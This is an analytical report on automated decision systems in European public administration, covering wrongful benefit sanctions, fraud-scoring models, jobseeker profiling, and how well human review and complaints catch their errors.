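Jobseekers in Sweden must report every month what they have done to find work. If a report does not arrive on time, the employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, can issue a warning or suspend the person's benefit. It has automated much of this process.

The system went wrong in the late 2010s, and its own officials were the first to notice. Wills reports in *Sweden*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, that they began to investigate because the computer was not generating letters to claimants that they expected. They finished their review in 2018 and concluded that 10% to 15% of the computer's decisions were probably wrong. The Swedish public broadcaster SVT made the matter public in February 2019. The fault may have affected up to 70,000 people, and it was unclear whether the agency could still identify and correct the wrong decisions. Some claimants had lost benefits,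 but this had evidently not been enough to expose the fault.

A later inspection shows how such errors arise. In February 2020 the agency issued 4,956 automatic sanctions to people on labour-market programmes who had not submitted their December report on time. IAF, the Swedish unemployment insurance inspectorate, examined 376 of them. In *Arbetsförmedlingens automatiska beslut om sanktioner* (2020), it judged that the automated process worked well overall but found that 8 of these sanctions had no legal basis. The people concerned had used up their 450 days of benefit, after which the agency may not sanction them. The software applied its rule correctly to the data it had, but the agency did not automatically receive the number of days used, which was in another authority's records.

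Scaled up to the whole month, this comes to about 105 wrongful sanctions, with a margin of error from 35 to 174. Although the 2% error rate is low, the agency runs this process every month, and the same fault would recur until it obtained the missing data.

### BOSCO and the electricity discount

Spain offers a discount on electricity bills to low-income households, large families and some pensioners. Suppliers check applications with the government's BOSCO software, which compares applicants' details with official records and reports whether they qualify.

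The Spanish transparency organisation Civio, which had built an online tool to help people apply for the discount, learned that BOSCO was rejecting applicants who seemed to qualify. They included people on a widow's pension whose income was low enough. The developers had translated the legal conditions into code incorrectly.

Civio asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two courts upheld the refusal. The Supreme Court overturned those decisions in judgment 1119/2025 of 11 September 2025 and recognised Civio's right to access the code. The ruling makes it easier for outsiders to examine software that decides on public entitlements, but it did not grant the discount to anyone BOSCO had refused. An individual applicant would have had little reason to bring such a lawsuit over an electricity bill.

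### School places in Gothenburg

In 2020 the city of Gothenburg used an algorithm to assign children to schools based on their families' addresses and preferences and the available places. The algorithm was supposed to give weight to how close each child lived to a school, but it measured distance in a straight line. A wide river runs through Gothenburg, so even a nearby school can be a long journey away if it is on the opposite bank. Parents knew the actual routes and noticed the problem as soon as they received the placements.

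Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and former lawyer, took the city to court over the placements and lost. By her account, the city described the algorithm as only a support tool, and the court left her to prove that the placements were unlawful. She could point to results that made no sense, but without access to the code she could not show how the algorithm had produced them.

The outcome was harsh because the city held all the evidence about its own software. A court could instead have required the city to explain the method once a parent had shown a pattern of implausible placements. The Italian Council of State came close to this in the teachers' case, when it treated the algorithm's obscurity as a defect in itself.

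### Why complaints find only some errors

People can complain about an error only if they know that something has happened. The families in Britain knew because their money stopped and they received a letter explaining why. But people who receive too small a benefit may never check it against the rules, and those who receive too much have a reason to keep quiet. Complaints are therefore a skewed sample of errors, with hardly any in the claimant's favour.

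The person must also realize that the decision is wrong. A Gothenburg parent could judge the distance to a school better than the software could. But a widow whom BOSCO refused knew her income and not how the software had interpreted the conditions, so she may well have believed an official-looking answer that she did not qualify.

Objecting also takes time, effort and sometimes money. HMRC asked eligible families for bank statements, travel tickets, and letters from a school and a doctor, often within a month, while they were short of income. It had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for them. Parents told journalists that they found HMRC's letters frightening. Some people give up at this point. Those with little money, poor health or limited command of the language seem likely to do so more often, so complaints will tend to underrepresent the people whom errors hurt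 most.

An objection has to reach someone who can act on it. IAF found nine cases in its Swedish sample in which the person had telephoned the agency before the sanction became final. Some said that they had submitted the report on time, others that they had been ill or that an employment officer had told them they need not report. These cases should have gone to an official instead of being decided automatically, but in eight of the nine, the information never reached the unit that decided. Employment officers told half of these eight callers to contact the unit themselves, and for the other half they only made a note in a different computer system. The agency also had fewer people to deal with such calls by then. According to AlgorithmWatch, it had laid off 1,700 employees after budget cuts in 2019, which increased its need to automate.

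In the second half of 2025, the low number of complaints to HMRC was no evidence that its decisions were right. Complaints about Child Benefit compliance stayed flat while HMRC wrongly suspended thousands of payments. Managers could see only the total for all Child Benefit compliance, not the number for this exercise. People whose income has just stopped telephone to get it back, and few of them also file a formal complaint.

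### Testing decisions that nobody has contested

An authority can avoid this dependence by checking decisions whether or not anyone objects, as the Swedish inspection did. IAF drew its cases from all of the month's automatic sanctions, and by reading 376 files it found a fault that probably affected about a hundred people every month. It could also see why the fault occurred, so the agency could search for everyone else affected. The agency's own sanctions unit had meanwhile announced plans for a larger check a few times a year to find another common error, in which people were sanctioned and an employment officer later removed them from the programme retroactively.

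HMRC could have done the same with little effort. By mid-September 2025 it had opened about 2,000 enquiries. If it had picked 200 of them at random and asked a few experienced officers to look at the payroll records, they would have found about 45 people with UK jobs, assuming the same rate as in the later check, which cleared 22% of the families. HMRC would then have known of the problem before it opened the other 21,800 enquiries. The pilot was no substitute for this test because it had used a different check, a shorter search period and more experienced staff, and each of those differences was a reason to test again.

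Checks of this kind become more necessary as officials see fewer ordinary cases. In *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, Roehl and Crompvoets (2025) examined automated decisions in four areas of Danish administration: illness benefits, help for people returning to work after a long illness, agricultural subsidies and property valuation. They chose areas that differed in how much people disagreed about the policy's aims and about what works. In all of them except the return-to-work scheme, software makes 70% to 80% of the decisions without an official's involvement. For agricultural subsidies, that is about 26,000 to 30,000 of the roughly 37,000 decisions made each year.

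Officials in these three areas do see some cases. If information is missing or a case requires judgment, the software suggests the next step to an official, who carries it out and returns the case to the system. This is a sensible use of their time, but it means they see only the cases the software has flagged as difficult. They never see wrong decisions that look routine, such as the Swedish sanctions against people without benefit days.

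Roehl and Crompvoets therefore include effective oversight and continuous quality assurance among six matters an authority must manage when it automates decisions. They observe that public bodies struggle to automate in ways that support good administration, and they do not present the Danish authorities as models. Another of the six matters is bringing together subject experts and software experts. HMRC's workshop shows why this is important, since operations staff, analysts and policy staff all took part, but nobody there formally assessed what would happen to eligible families without the payroll check. The remaining matters are the complexity of the systems, what people expect from the procedure, and whether they receive accurate and understandable reasons. Good reasons also make complaints more useful, because a claimant who can see which fact the software relied on can say if it is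 wrong.

Regular sampling has limits. A sample of 376 decisions will usually miss a fault that affects one in a thousand, so people affected by rare faults still need a way to object. Sampling also helps only if the checker can establish the facts. IAF found the eight wrongful sanctions because it obtained the number of benefit days from the other authority. If it had checked only the data in the employment service's own system, which the software used, it would have found missing reports and judged the sanctions correct.

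## Fraud scores and the staff who investigate

A fraud score determines whose file an official opens. The later steps are much the same everywhere. The official asks the claimant for evidence such as bank statements or invoices. If the evidence does not satisfy her, she refuses or cuts the benefit. The authority then reclaims what it has paid and may add a penalty. The official has the claimant's file, but in the Dutch and British systems described below she never learns what raised the score.

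### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. The tax administration paid this benefit in advance, based on parents' own estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settled any difference after the year ended. Honest mistakes were common because few parents could predict exactly what they would earn that year.

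From 2013 the administration used a risk classification model to estimate how likely each application was to be incorrect. It trained the model on earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model's inputs included income and family circumstances, and a low income raised the score. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand.

In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether a person had Dutch citizenship as an indicator from March 2016 to October 2018. Officials had also searched the records by nationality when they suspected organised fraud. The authority judged both practices unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million, partly for keeping old data on dual nationality that it should have deleted.

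The official who checked a high-scoring application received no explanation of the score. She could not tell whether it reflected an implausible number of childcare hours or the parents' citizenship, so she did not know which fact to check and could not see when the suspicion was discriminatory.

Officials were left largely to check whether the family's papers were complete, and they often did not tell parents which document was missing. Parents had to prove they had paid their own share of the costs. The administration read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove full payment had no right to any benefit for that year. If a family's childcare cost €12,000 and the state had paid €10,000 of it, parents who could document only €1,800 of their own €2,000 owed the state the whole €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading until October 2019.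 The administration also accused many parents with large debts of intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable payment plan.

Managers gave staff little reason to look for innocent explanations. In 2013 it emerged that gangs had claimed Dutch benefits for people living in Bulgaria. Politicians demanded a tougher line, and the government expected the money recovered to cover the cost of the extra anti-fraud work. A special team targeted childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud. It assumed that about 80% of an agency's customers were in the wrong, and stopped their benefits before anyone had examined the individual families. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the administration's lawyers, advised that it had acted wrongly towards the customers of one such agency and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

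The law, the managers and the model did different kinds of damage. The model influenced who was checked, and its use of citizenship wronged people even if an official later cleared them. But investigators had picked the agencies' customers by association, so the model does not explain why those customers lost their benefits. It also does not explain the size of the debts, since a parent chosen by lottery would have faced the same demand for €10,000 over the same missing receipt. Under a proportionate rule, a biased score would still have exposed immigrant families to unfair checks, but far fewer of them would have been ruined.

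Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, attribute the unjustified accusations against tens of thousands of families to an algorithm. That puts too much of the blame on the model. They rightly add, though, that such models were small parts of larger systems, whose staff could in theory have filtered out the flawed predictions but did not.

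A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the administration, ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed to the injustice, and the government resigned the following month. Victims receive at least €30,000 and can claim further losses. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them, but many were still waiting for a decision on their additional claims. The compensation scheme recognises parents who suffered from biased treatment, the harshness of the rules, or an unfounded accusation of intent or gross negligence, so its totals do not show how many of these parents the model had selected.

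### A British reviewer who does not see the score

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gives its reviewers even less information about the score, but for a better reason. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment and can request an advance. A machine-learning model trained on the outcomes of past requests estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. DWP refers high-risk requests to an employee before it pays.

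According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the employee receives no risk rating and does not learn that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in some requests that the model rated as low-risk. This removes the most direct route to automation bias, because employees cannot defer to a score they do not know. They may still guess that a request was referred because it looked suspicious. The strength of that hint depends on how many low-risk requests are mixed in, and DWP withholds the figures on the scale of the model's use.

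Being wrongly flagged does a claimant fairly little harm in this system, since the median delay for a high-risk request that staff approve is one day. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that officials used to routinely put flagged claims on hold while they investigated, until DWP changed its policy after feedback from claimants and elected representatives.

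Outsiders had to press the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for data on who gets flagged. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal analysis that found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee then criticised DWP for not doing enough to understand the technology's impact, and DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

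The July 2025 assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred requests from each group and how often staff then refused them. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff refuse the request. A value of 2 means the outcome was twice as likely for that group as for the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Refused by staff once referred |
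|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over (0.1% of the data) | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

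The model performs badly for people aged 55 to 65. It refers them nearly three times as often as the comparison group, but staff find grounds to refuse them little more than half as often. DWP accepts that the model is working less well than expected for older claimants and has said it will retrain it.

The result for non-UK nationals is more ambiguous. Staff refuse their referred requests about as often as those of UK nationals, which suggests that the model is not simply exaggerating their risk. But non-UK nationals are referred at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and a similar share of those referrals turn out to be unfounded, so honest non-UK applicants are checked more than twice as often as honest UK applicants. IMA (2026), a report by the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, accepts DWP's assurance that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model.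 Other inputs must therefore vary with nationality. DWP also states that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 lists it as part of race.

DWP is too generous in treating the figures for couples and for people with an illness as good outcomes on the grounds that both numbers in each row are below one. If staff refuse referred couples only a quarter as often as referred single people, the model probably still refers too many couples. Age is the only protected characteristic the analysis covers, because too few high-risk claimants had answered the optional questions about the others.

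This evaluation assumes the official's decision is correct, so it counts an honest claimant who fails to convince the official as a success for the model. To find such errors, a second official could decide a sample of the refused requests again, or the Department for Work and Pensions could count how many of the people refused were later found to be entitled.

DWP finds the model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraud as a random sample. (It says it combined low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions" for the comparison. If half of the sample were high-risk, the ratio could not exceed two, so DWP must have drawn the same percentage of each group or reweighted the results.) At 2.9 times the average fraud rate, most of the people referred are honest unless more than 17% of all requests are fraudulent. DWP does not publish that percentage, but it estimates that fraud and error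 account for at most £60 million of the £800 million paid in advances, or 7.5%.

The model's direct savings have been small. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from DWP's most senior official, put them at under £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, so staff rejected roughly one in 400 scored requests after a referral from the model. Schofield credited DWP's controls as a whole with preventing far more fraud indirectly.

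### Reviews of existing claims

DWP also checks people who already receive Universal Credit. In a Targeted Case Review, an agent goes through the claim with the claimant to see if the payments are right. By March 2025, agents had found errors, including underpayments, in 243,600 of 1,149,940 reviews (21%), according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The share fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third, when DWP carried out 923,630 reviews. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that DWP had expected a share higher than 20%.

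News emerged in November 2026 that DWP was testing a machine-learning model to pick claims for these reviews. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department's new permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the model helps officials prioritise cases and DWP would consider alternatives if it did not perform as expected. A spokesperson added that DWP staff would always decide the selected cases. DWP keeps some of the selection criteria confidential. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objected that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants, and that most reviews already burden people whose claims are correct.

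The 21% is the baseline the new model has to improve on. It doesn't measure the model's own performance, because reviews up to March 2025 used other ways of choosing claims. If the model raised the share of reviews that find something wrong to 30%, seven in ten of the people reviewed would still have nothing wrong with their claims.

The official who decides may also have little contact with the claimant. DWP planned for 5,930 full-time reviewing agents, some employed by the outsourcing company TP. *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, by the British anti-poverty charity CPAG, put the outsourced share at over 40%. If a contractor's agent collects the evidence and a DWP official signs the decision, the official depends on what the agent chose to ask and record.

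### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), gives 13 million households a score, which it recalculates every month. The score uses data on over 32 million people, according to *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement by the Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union that is suing the fund. Circumstances that raise a score include unemployment and receiving the minimum income or the disabled adults' allowance.

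CNAF (2026) calls the model a decision aid, which inspectors use to find the files most in need of a check. Local offices also select cases because of an inconsistency in the records or a report from another body. In those cases, the inspector has a particular fact to clear up. When a score prompts the inspection, she has only a probability, and she checks as much as she can because the fund wants inspections to cover every point that staff can verify. Any error she finds may be unrelated to what raised the score, and a thorough inspection of a low-scoring family might also have found one.

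CNAF introduced a new version of the model in January 2026, partly because the state now pre-fills claimants' income declarations. Households that reported income €150 below the pre-filled figure in each of at least two quarterly declarations were 2.9 times as likely to be targeted by the model, according to minutes of CNAF's ethics committee from October 2025. The committee heard that such corrections are rare and mostly mistaken, so the association may be sound. But families who correct the figure accurately also become more likely to be inspected.

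Fifteen organisations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, after the fund refused to withdraw it. They argue that it breaches data protection law and discriminates. Ten more joined in January 2026, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case. The claimants want the court to refer the matter to the CJEU. They also rely on a 2025 internal CNAF study that they say recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects.

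CNAF published the source code of the new version on 15 January 2026. Five days later it was still defending the secrecy of the current code in its pleadings, as La Quadrature du Net pointed out to the court. CNAF had also not published the 2018 model, which it was still using in 2024, the date of the challenged decision. In February La Quadrature du Net was still waiting for an answer to its request for that version, and the court had not yet ruled.

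### Who decides when a model selects

DWP calls the human decision "the ultimate safeguard". That defence has some merit for the final refusal or penalty, because an official looks at evidence and, in the case of advances, doesn't know the score. But if staff investigate everyone the model refers, the people who chose its data and threshold have already decided who gets investigated, and no official reconsiders that decision in individual cases.

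Good investigators cannot correct a skewed selection of cases. Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants each include 500 with incorrect claims. The authority checks 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, choosing at random within each, and its investigators never make a mistake. They will find about 100 incorrect claims in the first group and 50 in the second, and they will also check about 1,900 people whose claims are correct in the first group and 950 in the second. Every sanction is correct, and no investigator would notice a problem from her own files.

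The defence also depends on what an agency counts as an investigation. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share of those referrals investigators had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This may well be accurate, because the advances model refers requests to an employee for review, and DWP says that its claim reviews are not fraud investigations. But CPAG reports that a review can lead to recovery of the money and, where appropriate, a penalty or prosecution. The minister gave none of the rates the MP had asked for, although DWP had published some for advances a year earlier.

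In November 2025 a working group of CNAF's ethics committee warned of a real risk that a court would treat the process as an automated decision if it found the score decisive, even with a person involved. This follows the logic of the SCHUFA judgment. An agency can argue that the score does not decide the outcome, because a high score leads only to a check and inspectors often find nothing. That argument is stronger in the British case, which involved a one-day delay to an advance, than in the Dutch case, where families' payments stopped.

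Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight policies let agencies shift the blame for a faulty algorithm onto front-line staff. The Dutch officials could not question the model and had not written the recovery rule; people who never handled a file were responsible for both.

### Would random selection be better?

Agencies reply that without a model they would have to inconvenience a larger number of honest people. DWP once required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it would pay an advance, and it argues that demanding evidence from everyone again would slow all legitimate claims.

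The strength of this reply depends on what the agency would otherwise do. Suppose 5% of all claims are fraudulent, compared with 14.5% of those a model refers, which is 2.9 times the average. To find 100 fraudulent claims, staff would have to check about 2,000 random claims, 1,900 of them honest, but only about 690 of the model's referrals, 590 of them honest. Using the model would therefore spare about 1,310 honest people a check. If the agency instead has staff for 1,000 checks and will carry them all out either way, using the model reduces the number of honest people checked only from 950 to 855. The main effect is then that staff find 145 frauds instead of 50, and the honest people they check are those who resemble past suspects.

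The trial in Universal Credit reviews would be a good place to test the claim. DWP could select 2,000 cases for review with the model, 2,000 with its present method and 2,000 at random, without telling the reviewing agents how each case was selected. That is about 0.7% of a year's reviews and enough to distinguish an error rate of 20% from one of 25%. DWP should report overpayments and underpayments separately, with the sums involved, and say how many honest people were checked in each group. It already draws a random control sample for advances but publishes only the ratio of 2.9, not the two rates behind it. Schofield also concedes in the letter that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what share of advance requests is fraudulent.

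The trial would also have to record how a check affects people whose claims are correct, including the hours it takes, any interruption of payments, and how many give up a benefit they are entitled to. Little is known about these effects. The first empirical study of the reviews, by Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, drew on interviews with 22 claimants.

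Random checks are also useful because a model trained only on cases that officials chose to investigate learns whom those officials used to suspect. Buszydlik and colleagues think this is probably why a Rotterdam model, trained on cases that experts had selected, recommended vulnerable groups for re-examination too often. The model prompted 22% of the city's welfare fraud investigations in 2019. Rotterdam had also picked people at random in the past, so doing so again was practical. In France, CNAF's working group told the fund that a debate on random checks would be hard to avoid.

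## Jobseeker profiling and the caseworker's power to change the result

Employment services use profiling software to decide how much help a jobseeker gets. The software estimates how far a person is from finding work and puts her in a group, which affects whether the office offers her training, a subsidy or very little. Caseworkers are among the best-placed reviewers in public administration because they see the result, have usually just spoken to the jobseeker, and can change the result if they disagree. The British official who checks a benefit advance, by contrast, never sees the score.

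Poland used a computer system to profile jobseekers nationwide from 2014 to 2019. Staff could reject any of its results, and early statistics suggest that they did so in just under 1% of cases. Yet AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of local offices called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change.

### How the Polish system assigned a profile

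The profiling was part of a reform of the public employment service, which runs job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. The service could not afford to help everyone, and the government hoped to tailor the help to each person and spend its money more effectively.

A jobseeker's profile depended on 24 pieces of information. The office recorded eight at registration, including age, gender, disability, knowledge of foreign languages and length of unemployment. The other 16 came from an interview at the computer. As Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed*, each item carried between 0 and 8 points, and the final score determined the profile.

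The interview questions sounded open, but the caseworker had to pick each answer from a list. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 entries. If a jobseeker mentioned a bad back, a sick parent and a village without a bus, the caseworker had to choose the one entry that fitted best. She therefore influenced the result when she chose the answers and again when she accepted or rejected the profile, but the override statistics cover only the second decision.

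| Profile | Share of jobseekers | Intended for | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2–5% | Active, well-qualified people who could find a job fairly quickly | Little attention from staff, but possibly money to start a business or training vouchers |
| II | About two thirds | People who lacked skills or education but seemed promising | The widest choice of help and most of the resources |
| III | About 30% | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic disease, disability or addiction | Some help in theory, little in practice |

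The profile determined what a person could apply for. Even if a caseworker thought that a man in profile III would benefit from a course reserved for profile II, he could not take it unless somebody changed his profile, and according to Niklas the rules made that difficult. The law gave the jobseeker no right to learn how the computer had reached its result, to challenge it, or to demand that a human intervene.

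It is also hard to define a wrong profile. An inspector can check whether a claimant has used up her benefit days, but no record shows how far someone is from finding a job. The outcome doesn't show whether the profile was right either. If a woman in profile III is still unemployed a year later, the profile may have been correct, or she may have stayed unemployed because the office gave her no help.

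### What an override rate of 1% implies

Even without knowing the error rate, we can calculate the maximum share of errors that staff could have corrected with the button. Suppose they rejected 1% of all profiles and were right every time. They would have corrected a tenth of the errors if 10% of the profiles were wrong, and a twentieth if 20% were wrong. Open overrides could have corrected most of the errors only if fewer than 2% of the profiles were wrong, which seems optimistic for a points system that offices disliked so much.

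The national figure may also hide large differences between offices. If one office in ten rejected 10% of its profiles and the others rejected none, the national rate would still be 1%, assuming offices of equal size. The field research makes some such variation likely. AlgorithmWatch describes many places where the computer made the final decision and others where staff treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis.

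An office in the survey could have found the tool useless because its results were wrong, because staff already knew what it showed, or because there was no money to act on the results. The 44% therefore does not mean that caseworkers in those offices thought most profiles were wrong, but it does make it hard to read the low override rate as a sign of confidence in the tool.

### Why critical staff accepted the results

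In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why. Staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. Automation bias does not explain this well, since people who follow a machine out of misplaced trust would not be expected to complain about it. Sztandar-Sztanderska's later study of the same tool, *How Context Matters*, argues that research has concentrated on the cognitive limits that make people rely too much on automated systems and has neglected the circumstances in which they work. It identifies four types of factors that shape oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence fits roughly under these headings.

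The government introduced profiling as an advisory tool and left the final decision to staff, but the Ministry of Labour also wanted local offices to decide in a more standardised way. These aims conflicted because caseworkers who used their formal discretion to override the result made decisions less uniform.

The ministry could also see what the caseworker did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska list electronic surveillance among the policy factors, along with the ambiguity of the policy itself. Their sources include a ministry report on the reasons for changes of profile in 2014 and three reports on profiling data from 2015 and 2016. The ministry may only have wanted to find out where the tool went wrong, which would have been sensible. But a caseworker who wanted to avoid questions would accept the profile, because an override was more likely to draw the ministry's attention.

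AlgorithmWatch reports that staff accepted results mainly because they lacked time. A caseworker who sees 15 jobseekers a day would need another two and a half hours to spend ten extra minutes thinking about each profile. Staff also feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Local managers influenced how staff treated the profile, because they passed on the ministry's policy and could present the profile as an instruction or a suggestion.

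One difference between caseworkers that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska discuss is how far they saw the decision as their own responsibility. A caseworker who changes the computer's profile can no longer say that she followed the system if the result turns out badly. She may accept that risk more readily if she sees her job mainly as diagnosis rather than processing registrations, especially if her managers see it the same way.

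The caseworker could accept or refuse the computer's finished result, but her own assessment counted only if she refused it. The closed lists of answers left out much of what she had heard in the interview, so the profile could be wrong for reasons she knew but could not enter. The authorities also treated the scoring as confidential, which made a score hard to dispute because people could not tell which answer had produced it. Niklas reports much confusion about how the scoring worked among both clerks and jobseekers.

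These factors reinforce one another, so removing only one might change little. If an office doubled the time for each interview, a caseworker might notice more doubtful profiles and still accept them because her supervisor questions every change. Training her to recognise automation bias, a remedy in line with the AI Act, would help even less, because she already distrusts the tool. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she has the power to change the result and a fair amount of the information she needs, but the Polish offices failed to give her a good reason to use them.

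This research calls for some caution because most of it comes from a small group of people. Niklas also wrote AlgorithmWatch's account, and he and Sztandar-Sztanderska co-wrote an earlier report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation that campaigned on the issue. However, the override rate and the survey of offices come from official statistics, and the state's own auditors were also critical.

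### Changing the result without an override

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how some staff got the result they wanted by using their discretion to work around the profiling system "without overtly correcting it". According to Niklas, one strategy was to adjust the profile to what the unemployed person expected.

Caseworkers could easily influence the profile through the interview. If two of the 22 obstacles were about equally plausible, a caseworker could choose the one whose points favoured the profile she wanted. For a jobseeker close to the boundary between two profiles, one different answer could change the result. The computer would then show the profile she wanted and she would accept it, so the case would appear in the statistics as agreement between caseworker and computer.

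This makes the override rate misleading in a new way. We saw earlier that the rate mixes useful changes with harmful ones. With workarounds, it does not even count the changes. Here are three imaginary offices with 1,000 jobseekers each:

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles that caseworkers think are wrong | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Rejected openly | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Changed through the answers | 0 | 150 | 0 |
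| Left as they are | 0 | 40 | 190 |
| Recorded override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Results that staff actually changed | 1% | 16% | 1% |

Staff in office A are satisfied with the tool. Staff in offices B and C distrust it, but those in B often work around it, while those in C accept its results anyway. A ministry that sees only the override rate would conclude that all three offices agree with 99% of the results. The ceiling calculated above also does not hold for office B, because it applies only to open overrides.

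Office B's practice may get help to people whom the points system has misjudged, and it spares the caseworker an argument with her supervisor, but it has serious drawbacks. The files now contain answers chosen for their effect, so anyone who uses them to evaluate or improve the tool will draw the wrong conclusions. Nobody records a reason, so nobody can check whether the change was justified. The benefit is also likely to go to jobseekers who are persistent or whom the caseworker likes, while a quiet person with the same problems keeps her original profile. An open override avoids these problems, provided that staff can realistically make one.

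Jobseekers could also influence the result. Panoptykon obtained the interview questions through freedom of information requests, and the scoring rules after a court judgment. Publishing them helped jobseekers understand their profiles and helped some manipulate the result. A low score might therefore reflect the jobseeker's circumstances or preparation, or the caseworker's sympathy.

An employment service could detect workarounds without monitoring individual staff. It could save both the first and final answers and count how often later edits changed the profile. It could also plot the scores to see whether unusually many fell just inside the boundary of profile II and unusually few just outside, as would happen if caseworkers were steering people into that profile. The first method would miss staff who choose the convenient answer straight away, and the second wouldn't show whether caseworkers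 or jobseekers had chosen the answers, so the service would need to interview a sample of jobseekers again to find out how they got their scores.

### How the Polish system ended

Before the profiling was launched, the data protection authority and civil society groups criticised its lack of transparency and its handling of personal data. Jobseekers had no specific right to challenge their profiles, but many later complained about them under general administrative law.

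The Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, examined the profiling in a general review of the employment service. It found the profiling ineffective and capable of leading to discrimination. The scoring rules differed for women and men. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III, where they could expect the least help. Even a caseworker who suspected this pattern could only have changed profiles one at a time.

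In the decisive challenge, the Human Rights Commissioner argued before the Constitutional Tribunal that the government had decided which data the tool would use, when parliament should have set this out in a statute. The Tribunal agreed in 2018 and found a breach of the constitution. The government then proposed an amendment to abolish the profiling by December 2019.

The ruling protected jobseekers from this system, but on a ground unrelated to whether staff caught its mistakes. Parliament could have fixed the defect by writing the same 24 items into a law, and staff would have kept accepting the results for the same reasons as before. The accumulated complaints, the audit and the offices' own dissatisfaction probably made the political difference. The system had many critics and few defenders, so the government had little reason to try again.

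### Austria's model and the groups it created

The Austrian employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing a profiling model in 2016 and planned to make its use compulsory from January 2021. It called the model AMAS, short for labour market opportunities assistance system, but most Austrians know it as the AMS algorithm. The regression model estimated how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a given period.

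Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), lists the estimate's ten inputs: age group, gender, group of countries (based on nationality), education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and the duration of the case at the AMS. The estimate put each person in a group with high, medium or low chances. Most support was to go to the middle group. People with high chances would mainly get quick help finding a vacancy. Those with low chances would keep access to 90–95% of the support measures but lose the expensive specialised training, according to the marketing news site PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

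The plan assumes that the chance of finding work is a good guide to who benefits from training, which isn't obvious. If two people each have a 20% chance of finding a job, a course might raise one person's chance to 50% and the other's only to 22%. The model gives them the same score because it predicts their chance of finding work, not how much the course would change it. A counsellor who has talked to both may well know which of them would make use of the training. That knowledge is a better reason to depart from the score than a general belief that humans have better judgement than computers.

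### Gender and care duties

The Austrian model weighted gender and care duties, like its other inputs, by how people with the same characteristics had fared. If employers have been reluctant to hire mothers of small children, the model will tend to predict lower chances for them, and on average the prediction may be correct. The counsellor then has no error to correct. She may find it unfair that a woman's chances of expensive training depend on how employers treated other women, but her experience of the labour market will tend to confirm the score.

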